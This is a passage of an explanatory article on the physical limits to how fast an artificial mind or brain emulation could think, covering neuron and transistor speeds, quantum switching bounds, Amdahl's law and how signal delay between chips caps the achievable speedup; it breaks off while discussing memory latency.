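# Physical limits on how fast a mind could run: switching speed, signal delay, heat and the simulation of brain tissue

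## What it means for a mind to run faster than a human one

Neurons limit the speed of human thought. These nerve cells send one another electrical pulses, called spikes, along thin fibres called axons. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand spikes a second, and the fastest axons carry them at roughly the speed of a high-speed train. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals in wires travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A mind on electronic hardware might therefore think faster than a person. It could be an artificial intelligence built from scratch or a whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. Forecasters often estimate that such a mind could run about a million times faster than a human one. The actual gain would depend on the physics of switching, signalling and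 heat, and on how well the work of thinking divides among many processors.

The speedup factor, S, is the amount of thinking a mind does per unit of clock time, compared with a human. At S = 1,000 a mind lives through about 17 minutes in each second, and at S = 1,000,000 through about eleven and a half days. S is easy to calculate for an emulation. A simulated brain that gets through an hour of its life in one minute has S = 60. A machine that works quite unlike a brain has no simulated time to measure. The best substitute is the time a competent person would need for the same mental work, which makes S a rough figure.

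S applies only to thinking. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of what faster computing can and cannot do, Sandberg (2018) points out that the physical world is sluggish for a fast controller because machinery responds at its own speed. If a mind at S = 1,000 asks a person a question and gets the answer ten seconds later, the wait is nearly three hours for that mind.

### One fast mind or many copies

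Suppose a data centre runs a thousand copies of a mind, each at human pace. Together they do a thousand times as much thinking per second as one person, and in a day they can finish a thousand separate day-long jobs. But if a single problem would take a person three years, and each idea depends on the one before, the copies would still need about three years, while one mind at S = 1,000 would need about a day.

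The data centre has high throughput, meaning the total work done per second over all its parallel parts, but it lacks serial speed, which is how quickly one chain of dependent steps finishes. S measures serial speed. *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, illustrates the difference with a brain-sized neural network running on graphics processors (GPUs) of 2021. One GPU has enough raw computing power to run the network at the brain's own slow pace, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Storing the network therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs, which can then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. The throughput is about 1,000 times that of one brain, but S is still 1. Running many copies suits the hardware because they can all use a connection strength once it has been fetched from memory, whereas a single faster copy would need the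 whole memory read out more often. Similarly, when companies quote a language model's speed in tokens (word fragments) per second, the total over all users is a poor guide to how fast any one answer is produced.

More processors can solve some single problems faster. Sandberg's example is adding up a list of N numbers, which takes one processor a time proportional to N. With N processors, pairs of numbers can be added simultaneously, then pairs of the partial sums, and so on, so that 1,024 numbers take ten rounds instead of 1,023 additions in a row. Calculating the paths of three bodies that pull on one another by gravity cannot be split up this way, since each position depends on the one just before it. Extra processors can bring the running time down towards the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, but never below it.

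Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts this into a formula. If a fraction p of a job can be spread over N processors and the rest must run in sequence, the job finishes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If a job takes one processor 100 seconds, of which 1 second is strictly sequential (p = 0.99), ten processors finish it in 10.9 seconds, a speedup of 9.2. A hundred processors take 1.99 seconds, a speedup of 50, and a thousand take 1.1 seconds, a speedup of 91. A million processors get just short of 100, and the speedup can't exceed that unless someone makes the sequential steps run faster or finds a method with a shorter chain of them. Sandberg thinks the second option is well worth remembering, because people who approximate, or exploit features of the cases they care about, often do far better than the theory of a problem suggests.

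### The brain's own figures

Whether a mind has a long critical path depends on how the brain works. Judging that requires numbers, and several of the familiar ones are less reliable than their popularity suggests.

The usual ceiling given for a neuron's firing rate is 1 kHz, or a thousand spikes a second. Rates like this do occur, but rarely. Van Beugen, Gao and colleagues (2013), in *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission*, recorded bursts of tens of spikes at over 800 Hz in the cerebellum of awake rabbits and mice. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, found lower rates in the human cortex. They took tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients and drove 92 cells of the fastest-firing type with increasingly strong currents until their spikes began to fail. The cells reached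 338 Hz on average over half a second, and the shortest gap between two spikes in any of them corresponded to 856 Hz. An average neuron ordinarily fires far more slowly, at around 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

Neurons also take time to respond, because the cell membrane charges and leaks rather like a capacitor. Wang and colleagues measured the membrane's time constant, roughly the time a cell needs to get two thirds of the way to a new voltage, at about 10 milliseconds in those same fast cells. Budd and Kisvárday (2012) reviewed the delays in cortical circuits in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* and concluded that the time neurons spend combining their inputs is mostly of the same order as the time signals spend in the axons.

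Textbooks give a range of 0.5 to 120 metres per second for the speed of nerve signals, which travel fastest in thick axons with a fatty insulating sheath and slowest in thin bare ones. The highest speeds occur in thick fibres in the nerves of the body. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque's, found no human fibre thicker than 9 micrometres, and it cites about 50 m/s for a 10-micrometre fibre in a cat's peripheral nerve. Signals between regions of the human brain typically travel more slowly still. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) gave brief electrical pulses to the brain surface of 74 epilepsy patients and timed the response at other electrodes. In adults, the speed along long-range bundles was about 3 to 6 m/s. That timing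 probably includes some of the receiving cells' own delay, which would make the fibres themselves a little faster. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, used electrodes deep in the brains of 17 people and found a similar pattern, with a great many slow connections and a few very fast ones.

The whole human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. *Brain Efficiency* uses 10, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12, and Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses 20.

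The number of neurons sharing that power is disputed. The standard figure is 86 billion, which *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced to four male brains. A sample that small shows only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. A second team applied the same method to five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap. Roberto Lent, whose group produced the lower count, still defended the familiar number in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025), which stressed how hard such post-mortem work is. The disagreement hardly matters for questions of speed, since the whole range spans less than a factor of two.

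Synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another, matter more and are harder to count. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, based on five young men. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion. There are no good counts for the rest of the brain, so AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* extrapolates from the neocortex, which makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy. Scaling by volume gives the whole brain 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex, and scaling by energy gives 2.3 times as many. With 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the total would be 180 to 320 trillion. Carlsmith allows a wider range, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

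The brain's throughput, in synaptic events per second, is its number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate of its neurons. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts estimates between 18 trillion and 640 trillion events per second, assuming that busy neurons have the same number of synapses as quiet ones. A round figure of 10¹⁴ per second is well within that range.

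### Where the million comes from

The simplest argument for a very fast mind divides the speed of electronic parts by the speed of biological ones. *Brain Efficiency* compares a 1 GHz clock with neurons firing at 1 kHz, and wires that carry signals at half the speed of light with axons that carry them at 100 m/s. Both ratios are about a million. This agreement gives the argument much of its appeal, because a machine whose parts compute and communicate a million times faster looks like a brain running a million times faster. The distances also match, since a fast axon carries a signal about 10 centimetres in the millisecond between two spikes, and a wire carries one about as far in one tick of a 1 GHz clock.

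The result depends heavily on which parts are compared, though. With a 3 GHz clock, which is ordinary today, and the brain figures above, the same division gives very different answers.

| Comparison | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest nerve fibre and wire | 120 m/s | 150 million m/s | 1.25 million |
| Highest firing rate and clock rate | 1 kHz | 3 GHz | 3 million |
| Sustained maximum of fast human cortical cells and clock rate | 338 Hz | 3 GHz | 9 million |
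| Long-range fibres in the adult brain and wire | 3–6 m/s | 150 million m/s | 25–50 million |
| Average firing rate and clock rate | 0.1–2 Hz | 3 GHz | 1.5–30 billion |

Nobody takes the last row as a forecast of S, because a clock tick and a spike are different amounts of work. The same reason applies to the other clock-rate rows. A spike reaches a few thousand synapses, and billions of neurons across the brain handle their inputs at the same time. A single 3 GHz processor that handled one synaptic event per tick would need about nine hours to simulate one second of brain activity, assuming 10¹⁴ events per second. The simulated mind would run about 33,000 times slower than a person, even though the processor's parts are a million times faster than the brain's.

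Real chips do many operations per clock tick. Carlsmith puts the V100, an older GPU, at up to 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. If each synaptic event took one operation and memory didn't slow the chip down, one chip could match the speed of one brain. A millionfold speedup would then take a million chips, all running the same mind.

The brain's figures give some reason to think that so many chips could work together. If each neuron in a chain takes about 10 milliseconds to respond, a second of thought contains only about a hundred such steps in sequence, while 10¹⁴ synaptic events take place in parallel. The critical path is therefore very short compared with the total work, and extra processors help most in that situation. A simulation that follows each neuron in finer time steps has a longer chain. But the machine must finish every step on schedule. At S = 1,000,000, a 10-millisecond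 step shrinks to 10 nanoseconds, about thirty ticks of a 3 GHz clock. In that time each chip has to fetch its data, work out what its neurons do and get the results to whichever other chips need them. The component ratio doesn't account for any of this. It shows that the parts are fast enough to make a large S worth discussing, but it doesn't give a value of S for any complete machine.

### When a limit binds

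Every design has limits, most of which don't matter at low speeds. A limit binds at the speedup beyond which going faster takes disproportionately more hardware or power, or becomes impossible. If doubling the speed takes twice the hardware and twice the power, no limit is binding yet, because an hour of the mind's experience still uses the same amount of energy and hardware time.

The 100-second job shows how gradually the critical path can begin to limit the speedup. Ten processors use 109 processor-seconds in total, little more than the original 100. A hundred processors use 199, about twice the original, and a thousand use about 1,100. The critical path began to limit the gain well before the job ran 50 times faster, even though the maximum possible speedup was 100 times.

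*Brain Efficiency* estimates that a brain-like computer drawing 10 watts at the brain's pace would draw about 10 megawatts at a million times that pace. Power rises in exact proportion to speed because each thought uses the same energy as before. The main constraint is removing ten megawatts of heat from something the size of a head. A designer can ease that constraint by spreading the machine out, but this makes signal delays longer.

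Some limits on a mind's speed come from the laws of physics, and others from known engineering. Physical limits, such as the speed of light, hold for any machine anyone will ever build. Engineering limits, such as clock rates of a few gigahertz, describe what people can make now and may be overcome. The gap between the two is much larger for switching speed than for signal speed. Sandberg puts the switching speed of current computers about five orders of magnitude below the hard limit for ordinary matter, whereas signals in cables and optical fibres already travel at half the speed of light or better. Future engineers might improve switching a great deal, but they can at most double the speed of these signals.

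Cost can stop a project well before physics or engineering does. Sandberg expects competing users to speed up until the price of more speed cancels the gain from it. A mind at S = 10,000 could be physically possible and within reach of known engineering, yet never run because ten thousand slower copies did the same work for less.

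## How quickly a computing element can change state

A mind can't think faster than its parts can switch, but both neurons and processor clocks are far slower than the physical limit on switching speed.

| What changes state | Shortest time | Speed relative to a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, from one spike to the next | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Processor, one clock tick at 3 GHz | 0.33 nanoseconds | 3 million |
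| Fastest single transistors | about 1 picosecond | 1 billion |
| Molecules, before their bonds break | about 1 femtosecond | 1 trillion |
| Atomic nuclei | about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |

A picosecond is 10⁻¹² seconds and a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵. Sandberg describes a gap of about five orders of magnitude between the length of a clock tick and the time a bond takes to break, and single transistors already switch fast enough to close nearly half of it. The nuclear figure comes from an older review, Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), and is much more speculative, since nobody knows whether matter that dense can form stable structures that compute.

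### Why clocks stopped at a few gigahertz

In 2006, Milton Feng and his students built a transistor that reached 765 GHz at room temperature, according to the University of Illinois' *The World's Fastest Transistor* (2025). One cycle at that frequency lasts 1.3 picoseconds. Compound Semiconductor's *Transistor teams meet the need for speed* describes a Northrop Grumman device with a top frequency of 1,200 GHz, a figure the company extrapolated from measurements. In June 2026, a Korean team reached 742 GHz in gallium nitride, a record for that material, according to Semiconductor Today's *IVWorks' reGaN technology enables first 742GHz GaN HEMT* (2026).

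Records like these usually measure how well one transistor amplifies a weak, rapidly varying signal. But in a processor, signals pass through chains of logic gates, each made of several transistors, and every clock cycle has to last long enough for the slowest chain to finish.

Designers can shorten the chain of gates that must switch in each clock cycle by splitting each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line, and starting the next instruction before the last one has finished. *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors with an accompanying analysis, shows an increase from two stages in Intel's 80386 of 1985 to more than thirty in a late version of the Pentium 4. If clock rates had risen only as fast as the gates themselves, processors of the early 2010s would have run at about 500 MHz. Some of the rise in clock rates was therefore a gain in throughput more than in serial speed,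 because an instruction that needs the previous one's result often still has to wait for it.

Clock speeds then stopped rising. *CPU DB* dates the stagnation from about 2000. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) points to 2004, when Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz chip, and The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives 2007. Industry forecasters had expected 10 GHz from a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

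Gates kept getting faster during the plateau in clock speeds, but chips that used the extra speed would have run too hot. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of how fast a switch can be. Manufacturers had limited heat in earlier generations by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. The Shape of Code explains that this became difficult below about one volt, and that the insulating layer inside each transistor began to leak current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers went back to longer chains of gates per clock tick and used their additional transistors to put more processors on each chip.

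### The quantum speed limits

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any switch can change state. To hold a bit, a device needs two states that a measurement can always tell apart, which physicists call orthogonal states. A quantum state that changes over time combines several energy levels, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system reaches an orthogonal state only when these oscillations have drifted far enough out of step, which happens faster when the energies are further apart.

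There are two standard bounds on the time t that this takes:

t ≥ h / 4ΔE (Mandelstam and Tamm, 1945)

t ≥ h / 4E (Margolus and Levitin, 1998)

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, ΔE is the standard deviation of the system's energy, and E is its average energy above the lowest possible level. Both limits apply to every isolated system with fixed energy levels.

The older bound depends only on the spread in a system's energy. A system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread if it has a small chance of being at a very high level, so this bound alone would allow it to switch almost instantly. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, proved that it can't. The simplest system that reaches their limit is an equal combination of two levels, one at zero energy and one at 2E, where E is the average energy. It flips to an orthogonal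 state in exactly h/4E, and then flips back. Its spread equals its average energy, and *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, by Levitin and Toffoli (2009), confirmed that this is the case in which a system can meet both bounds exactly.

Take a switch with an average energy of one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. That is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the shortest possible switching time is

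6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ / (4 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds,

or about one femtosecond. But a system that only flips back and forth between two states isn't computing much. Margolus and Levitin showed that a long sequence of different states takes at least h/2E per step, twice as long, which makes about two femtoseconds at one electronvolt.

Transistors switch far more slowly than this limit allows. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the energy of one operation in a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. In principle, that much energy could flip a bit in less than two attoseconds (an attosecond is a thousandth of a femtosecond), hundreds of thousands of times faster than the best transistors. Electronic logic is so much slower because it moves a great many electrons for every bit. The energy in the bounds has to be present in the switch, but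 in principle the switch could keep it for the next operation instead of giving it off as heat.

### Why molecules can't switch faster than about 10¹⁵ times a second

Putting more energy into a switch can make it faster, until the energy destroys the material. Margolus and Levitin also give a limit for long sequences of states. The number of distinct states per second can't exceed the system's highest energy level divided by h. At 10¹⁵ changes per second, that level must be at least 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Each bond in diamond has an energy of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, according to Sandberg's 1999 review. A molecular switch running at that rate would therefore have to use states energetic enough to break its own bonds.

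The ceiling is only approximate. Laser pulses have switched a current in a graphene transistor on and off in about 0.63 femtoseconds without destroying it. A computer would need billions of such switches working continuously and driving one another. *Petahertz electronics* (2024), a review of circuits that operate at the frequency of light, still describes digital logic on a chip as a goal.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

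The most extreme figure for computing speed comes from Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Lloyd assumed that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could use all of its energy for computing, including the energy in its mass. By E = mc², that is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing by h/4 gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Nobody could build a mind this way. To use its mass as energy, the machine would have to become a plasma at nearly a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to remove its errors. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing them would take a flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts through a one-litre box, slightly more than the total output of the Sun.

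The figure is also a total for the whole machine, whose 10³¹ bits would each flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. A signal would need a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre box, so a chain of steps that each waited for a signal from the far side would advance only 3 billion times a second, the clock rate of an ordinary desktop processor. Lloyd shows that dividing the same energy among more gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged. A designer who wanted serial speed would instead concentrate the energy in a few gates close together.

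Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of matter stored one bit, and the bits interacted through the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second. This agrees with the bond-energy ceiling because the same forces hold molecules together. Markov considers Lloyd's ultimate limits too loose to affect practical computers.

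### Does energy limit computation as such?

The physicist Rolf Landauer joked that anyone can write a formula like E = h/t on a napkin and call it a fundamental limit, but "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins." The Margolus–Levitin bound is a theorem about how soon a system can reach an orthogonal state. Using it as a limit on computing also assumes that every operation takes the computer to a new orthogonal state.

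Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a computer doesn't have to pass through a new orthogonal state for each operation. The design has a clock whose position determines which operations the machine has carried out. The clock starts as a wave spread over about as many positions as the program has operations, whereas an ordinary computer's clock would sit at one position at a time. As the wave moves, it always overlaps heavily with where it was a moment before, so the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however long the program is. A million operations then take roughly the minimum time the energy bound allows for a single flip. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and a review, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), repeats the point.

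In Jordan's basic design, the energy needed falls as the program gets longer, but the number of operations per second doesn't rise, which limits the design's relevance to a fast mind. Raising that number would take stronger forces between the machine's parts, and Jordan leaves open whether there is a way around this. In a machine made of molecules, chemistry limits those forces, so the ceiling of about 10¹⁵ operations per second probably still holds. Whether the design could tolerate noise is also an open question.

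Jordan suggests that a firmer limit would come from how densely a machine can pack its bits and how fast signals travel between them. For neighbouring atoms in diamond exchanging signals at the speed of light, Sandberg calculates a minimum time of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. That is about a thousand times shorter than the switching time at which bonds start to break, so in ordinary matter bonds would break before a machine reached this limit.

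*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017) describes another exception, a problem that a single quantum bit, or qubit, can solve faster than any classical device controlled by equally strong fields, because a qubit can store information in states that aren't fully distinguishable. The result covers one specially chosen problem, and nobody has shown that it extends to the work a mind does.

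Classical systems have speed limits too, so avoiding quantum effects does not remove them. *Quantum Speed Limits Across the Quantum-to-Classical Transition* (2017) and *Quantum Speed Limit is Not Quantum* (2017) derived corresponding limits for classical systems by different routes. Physicists had long assumed that the limits disappear in classical mechanics, because the quantum bounds shrink to zero as h does.

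### Why a quantum computer wouldn't help

Quantum computers solve certain problems quickly because they need fewer operations. Grover's algorithm can search a million possibilities in roughly a thousand steps, and Shor's algorithm factors large numbers in far fewer steps than any known classical method, but neither shortens the individual steps. Markov notes that quantum computers have no advantage in sorting and several other everyday tasks, and therefore don't offer faster general-purpose computing. If a mind's next thought depends on the last one through ordinary logic, a quantum computer has to work through the same sequence of steps.

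Some quantum computers switch as fast as their energy allows, and Lloyd pointed out that early machines already did. But these early machines used very little energy. At a billionth of an electronvolt, the fastest possible flip takes about a microsecond, thousands of times longer than a processor's clock tick.

Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, proposes a different use of quantum physics that would shorten every step of a computation, even in an ordinary classical program. Every computer has a control system, a physical process that triggers one operation after another. Woods proves that if this system behaves classically, the rate of operations can grow only with the square root of the power supplied, so a hundred times the power gives at most ten times the speed. If the control system is in a suitable quantum state, the rate can grow almost in proportion to the power, and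 the data can stay classical. This is the most direct theoretical route to greater serial speed, but Woods derives only how the rate scales and doesn't estimate it for any real device, so it's unclear whether such a computer would be faster than one built from transistors.

### The speedup at which switching would bind

If switching were the only limit, a mind's speed would depend on how many consecutive clock ticks each step of its thinking takes. Suppose a simulated brain advances in steps of one millisecond, every neuron has its own circuit, and signals between circuits take no time. If a 3 GHz circuit could finish a step in one tick, the speedup S would be 3 million.

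A real step takes longer because a neuron with 4,096 inputs has to add them up, which takes twelve rounds if the circuit adds them in pairs, then update its voltage and determine whether it fires. Twenty ticks would be a reasonable allowance for a very simple model neuron on purpose-built hardware, but more detailed models or more general hardware could need thousands. The economist Robin Hanson has used a figure of 10,000.

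| Length of one tick | S at 20 ticks per step | S at 10,000 ticks per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 nanoseconds (today's processors) | 150,000 | 300 |
| 1 picosecond (fastest transistors) | 50 million | 100,000 |
| 1 femtosecond (bond-energy ceiling) | 50 billion | 100 million |

If the simulation can advance ten milliseconds at a time, about the response time of a cortical neuron, every value of S is ten times higher. At today's clock rates, switching time would then limit S to between 300 and 1.5 million. A millionfold speedup is just possible at the top of that range, with the simplest neurons and the longest steps. If whole circuits could tick as fast as the best single transistors switch, a millionfold speedup would be possible even at 10,000 ticks per ten-millisecond step. The bond-energy ceiling wouldn't limit S to less than 100 million in any of these cases.

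## Signal delay and the size of the machine

Today's clock rates would allow a speedup of about 150,000 for a brain made of very simple simulated neurons, but only if signals between circuits took no time. The faster a mind runs, the less time each signal has to arrive, so a fast mind needs a small machine.

### How width limits speedup

A signal travelling along an axon at 100 m/s takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross the 15 centimetres of a human brain. If a machine simulates that brain at speedup S, the same signal has to cross the machine in 1.5 milliseconds divided by S, or the rest of the simulation has to wait for it. At S = 1,000 the limit is 1.5 microseconds, in which a signal moving at half the speed of light can travel 225 metres.

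In general, if two parts of a mind must exchange a signal within a biological time τ, and the machine's signals travel at speed v, the distance L between the parts can be no more than

L = vτ / S.

If v is half the speed of light and τ is 1.5 milliseconds, vτ is 225 kilometres, so the machine can be at most 225/S kilometres wide.

| Width of the machine | Highest S, axons at 100 m/s (τ = 1.5 ms) | Highest S, axons at 5 m/s (τ = 30 ms) |
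|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre (a single chip) | 22.5 million | 450 million |
| 15 centimetres (a brain) | 1.5 million | 30 million |
| 100 metres (a large computer hall) | 2,250 | 45,000 |

For a machine as wide as a brain, the limit on speedup is the speed of the machine's signals divided by the speed of the axons. The popular figure of a million is this ratio, so it implicitly assumes a brain-sized machine. A machine ten times as wide has a limit one tenth as high. Adding processors doesn't raise the limit, and usually lowers it, because they take up space.

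Most of the brain's long-range fibres are much slower than 100 m/s, so the last column uses 5 m/s, a typical speed for them. At that speed a signal needs 30 milliseconds to cross the brain, which makes every limit twenty times higher. An emulation would still have to deliver the few fast signals on time. Its designers could try to place the regions that exchange those signals close together, and the true limit would then lie somewhere between the two columns.

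These limits are tight enough to matter with ordinary processors. At S = 150,000, the machine could be at most 1.5 metres wide if it had to match the signal delays of the fastest axons, and 30 metres wide for the slower ones. In a wider machine, signal delay would limit the mind's speed before switching speed did.

A mind could be larger if its distant parts seldom had to exchange signals quickly. In a 1999 review, Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds, and calculates that a human-speed mind could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. The same allowance gives 30 kilometres at S = 1,000 and 30 metres at S = 1,000,000. This works only if compact modules do the fast processing locally and slower systems intervene to regulate them. Sandberg thinks the brain is organised roughly like this, and that a larger mind could have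 more such levels. The designer of an artificial mind could plan for this structure from the start, but an emulation has to keep its original's timing.

### Why real signals fall behind light

The thin wires inside a chip are the first obstacle. A wire has resistance and also capacitance, so charge has to flow in before the voltage at the far end changes. Doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the charge needed, so the signal takes four times as long. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, note that designers can avoid this by using amplifiers to regenerate the signal at intervals. If a wire with a delay of 100 units is split into ten equal pieces, each piece has a delay of 1 unit, for a total of 10 plus the delay of the ten amplifiers.

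Smaller chips make the problem worse because their wires are thinner, which leaves the current less metal to flow through and raises the resistance. *The Impact of TaS2-Augmented Interconnects on Circuit Performance* adds that electrons scatter off the side walls of very narrow wires, so the metal itself conducts less well.

 

That 2024 paper warns that wires could become the bottleneck in advanced chips. *Control of Cu morphology on TaN barrier and combined Ru-TaN barrier/liner substrates* (2024) likewise concludes that faster transistors bring no benefit unless the delay in the wires between them also falls.

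Between chips, signals travel through thicker cables or optical fibre, and distance matters in a simpler way. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) splits the time for a message into two parts:

T = M/B + D/v

M is the size of the message, B the bandwidth (how much data the link carries per second), D the distance and v the signal speed, about 200 million m/s in ordinary fibre. At 100 gigabytes per second, a one-kilobyte message takes 10 nanoseconds to send but 500 nanoseconds to travel through 100 metres of fibre, so more bandwidth would barely help. Hollow-core fibre, which guides light through a gas-filled channel instead of solid glass, carries signals at close to the speed of light. It saves about 1.55 microseconds per kilometre, or 31%, according to *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026). Across a 100-metre hall, that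 is only about 160 nanoseconds.

The equipment at the ends of the cable and the switches that direct messages between cables add much more delay than that. In *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026) timed a message from one current GPU to another and back through a single switch. The round trip took 1,610 nanoseconds, and the steps inside the first chip accounted for less than a tenth of it. The team couldn't measure the remaining parts separately, so it assumed 300 nanoseconds for each pass through the switch and attributed much of the rest to the sending and receiving circuits, whose tasks include correcting transmission errors.

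Messages in large machines can need more than one hop between chips. Thürmer and colleagues modelled 512 chips, each linked directly to nine others, adding up a number from every chip and giving all of them the total. The fastest methods took nine rounds of messages. At 0.52 microseconds per round, the delay alone came to 4.7 microseconds.

### Waiting for the slowest message

Messages also queue. Chips that work in step tend to send their results at the same moment, and *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes how these bursts pile up at the switches. The chips then cannot continue until the slowest message arrives.

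*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) collects the shortest and longest delays that earlier studies found on several large systems. Delays ranged from 1.9 to 132 microseconds on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo and from 17 to 537 microseconds on Amazon's cloud. On Alps, a Swiss machine with a different type of network, they ranged only from 3.6 to 6.5 microseconds, so good engineering can avoid much of the queueing.

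Even rare delays can considerably slow a mind that runs in lockstep. If one message in a thousand is late and each step of the simulation depends on 5,000 messages, more than 99% of steps will be late. Bonato and colleagues calculate a smaller effect for training a large language model, where raising the delay of 1% of messages from 5 to 250 microseconds slowed the work by no more than 1%. But they take a weighted average of a run in which every message is fast and one in which every message is slow, which doesn't model many chips waiting for one late message.

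Even when no data are late, chips need a way to confirm that all the data for a step have arrived. The usual method is a barrier, at which every chip signals that it has finished and waits for the same signal from the others. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Microsecond Matters* that a barrier among GPUs takes more than a microsecond. If a simulated brain advanced in steps of one millisecond with one such barrier per step, S couldn't exceed 1,000 even if the computing took no time.

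Shen and colleagues removed the barriers. One of their methods packs a small flag into each piece of data so that the receiver can detect its arrival. Without the barriers, adding up small amounts of data across four GPUs took 2.37 microseconds, compared with 11.0 for a standard method. They put the hardware's minimum at 1.4 microseconds, made up of one trip between chips (0.79) and two exchanges with the memory on a chip (0.31 each).

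### What today's delays allow

For each measured delay, the table gives the distance a signal could travel in that time at half the speed of light, and the speedup at which a fast axon's 1.5-millisecond trip across the brain would shrink to the length of the delay. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) reports round trips of 16 to 24 microseconds between two H100 GPUs, and the table uses half of those times for the data-centre network.

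| Path | Delay | Distance at half light speed | Highest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest shared memory on a GPU | 14 ns | 2 m | 107,000 |
| Largest memory on the same chip | 140 ns | 21 m | 11,000 |
| GPU to GPU in one rack, one way | 0.79 µs | 120 m | 1,900 |
| Between supercomputer nodes, at best | 1.2–3.6 µs | 180–550 m | 400–1,300 |
| GPU to GPU over a data-centre network, one way | 8–12 µs | 1.2–1.8 km | 120–190 |
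| Between nodes of Leonardo, at worst | 132 µs | 20 km | 11 |

The delay between two GPUs in the same rack is therefore equal to the delay through 120 metres of cable alone. With the fastest axons, ordinary GPU hardware couldn't run a brain spread over many chips much faster than S = 2,000, however small the room. If each crossing is allowed 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to about 38,000 within a rack and a few thousand across a data-centre network.

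Most of this delay comes from engineering rather than the speed of light. A signal travelling at half the speed of light would cover two metres in 13 nanoseconds, a sixtieth of the time a message between GPUs takes now. Buyers have also had little reason to pay for shorter delays. In Bonato and colleagues' model of a training run on 4,096 GPUs, delays below about 50 microseconds hardly affected the running time. Raising the delay to a millisecond nearly tripled the time per round of training, from 11 to 31 seconds.

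Demand for quick answers from language models has begun to change this. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends networks with fewer hops, switches that add up the numbers passing through them, and processors placed beside the network connection. It also suggests using an old value when a message is late, if the result is still good enough. A language model's chips always exchange data in the same pattern, so Thürmer and colleagues propose replacing switches that route each message separately with optical paths that operators set up once and leave in place. In their simulations, this made answers up to 65% faster. The approach might also suit an emulation, since most of a brain's wiring stays the same from one second to the next.

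### Why fast memory has to be small

A mind also has to fetch its memories and connection strengths, and distance limits how many it can reach in a given time. A signal moving at speed v can travel out a distance of vt/2 and return in time t. The memory within reach lies inside a sphere of that radius, so the amount grows at most as the cube of t, or as the square on a flat chip. A mind that runs ten times faster has a tenth of the time for each fetch, so it can reach at most a thousandth as much memory, or a hundredth on a flat chip.

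Real computers have a series of memories that get larger and slower with distance from the processor. Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, measured the delays of these memories on an H100 GPU by making each fetch depend on the result of the last.

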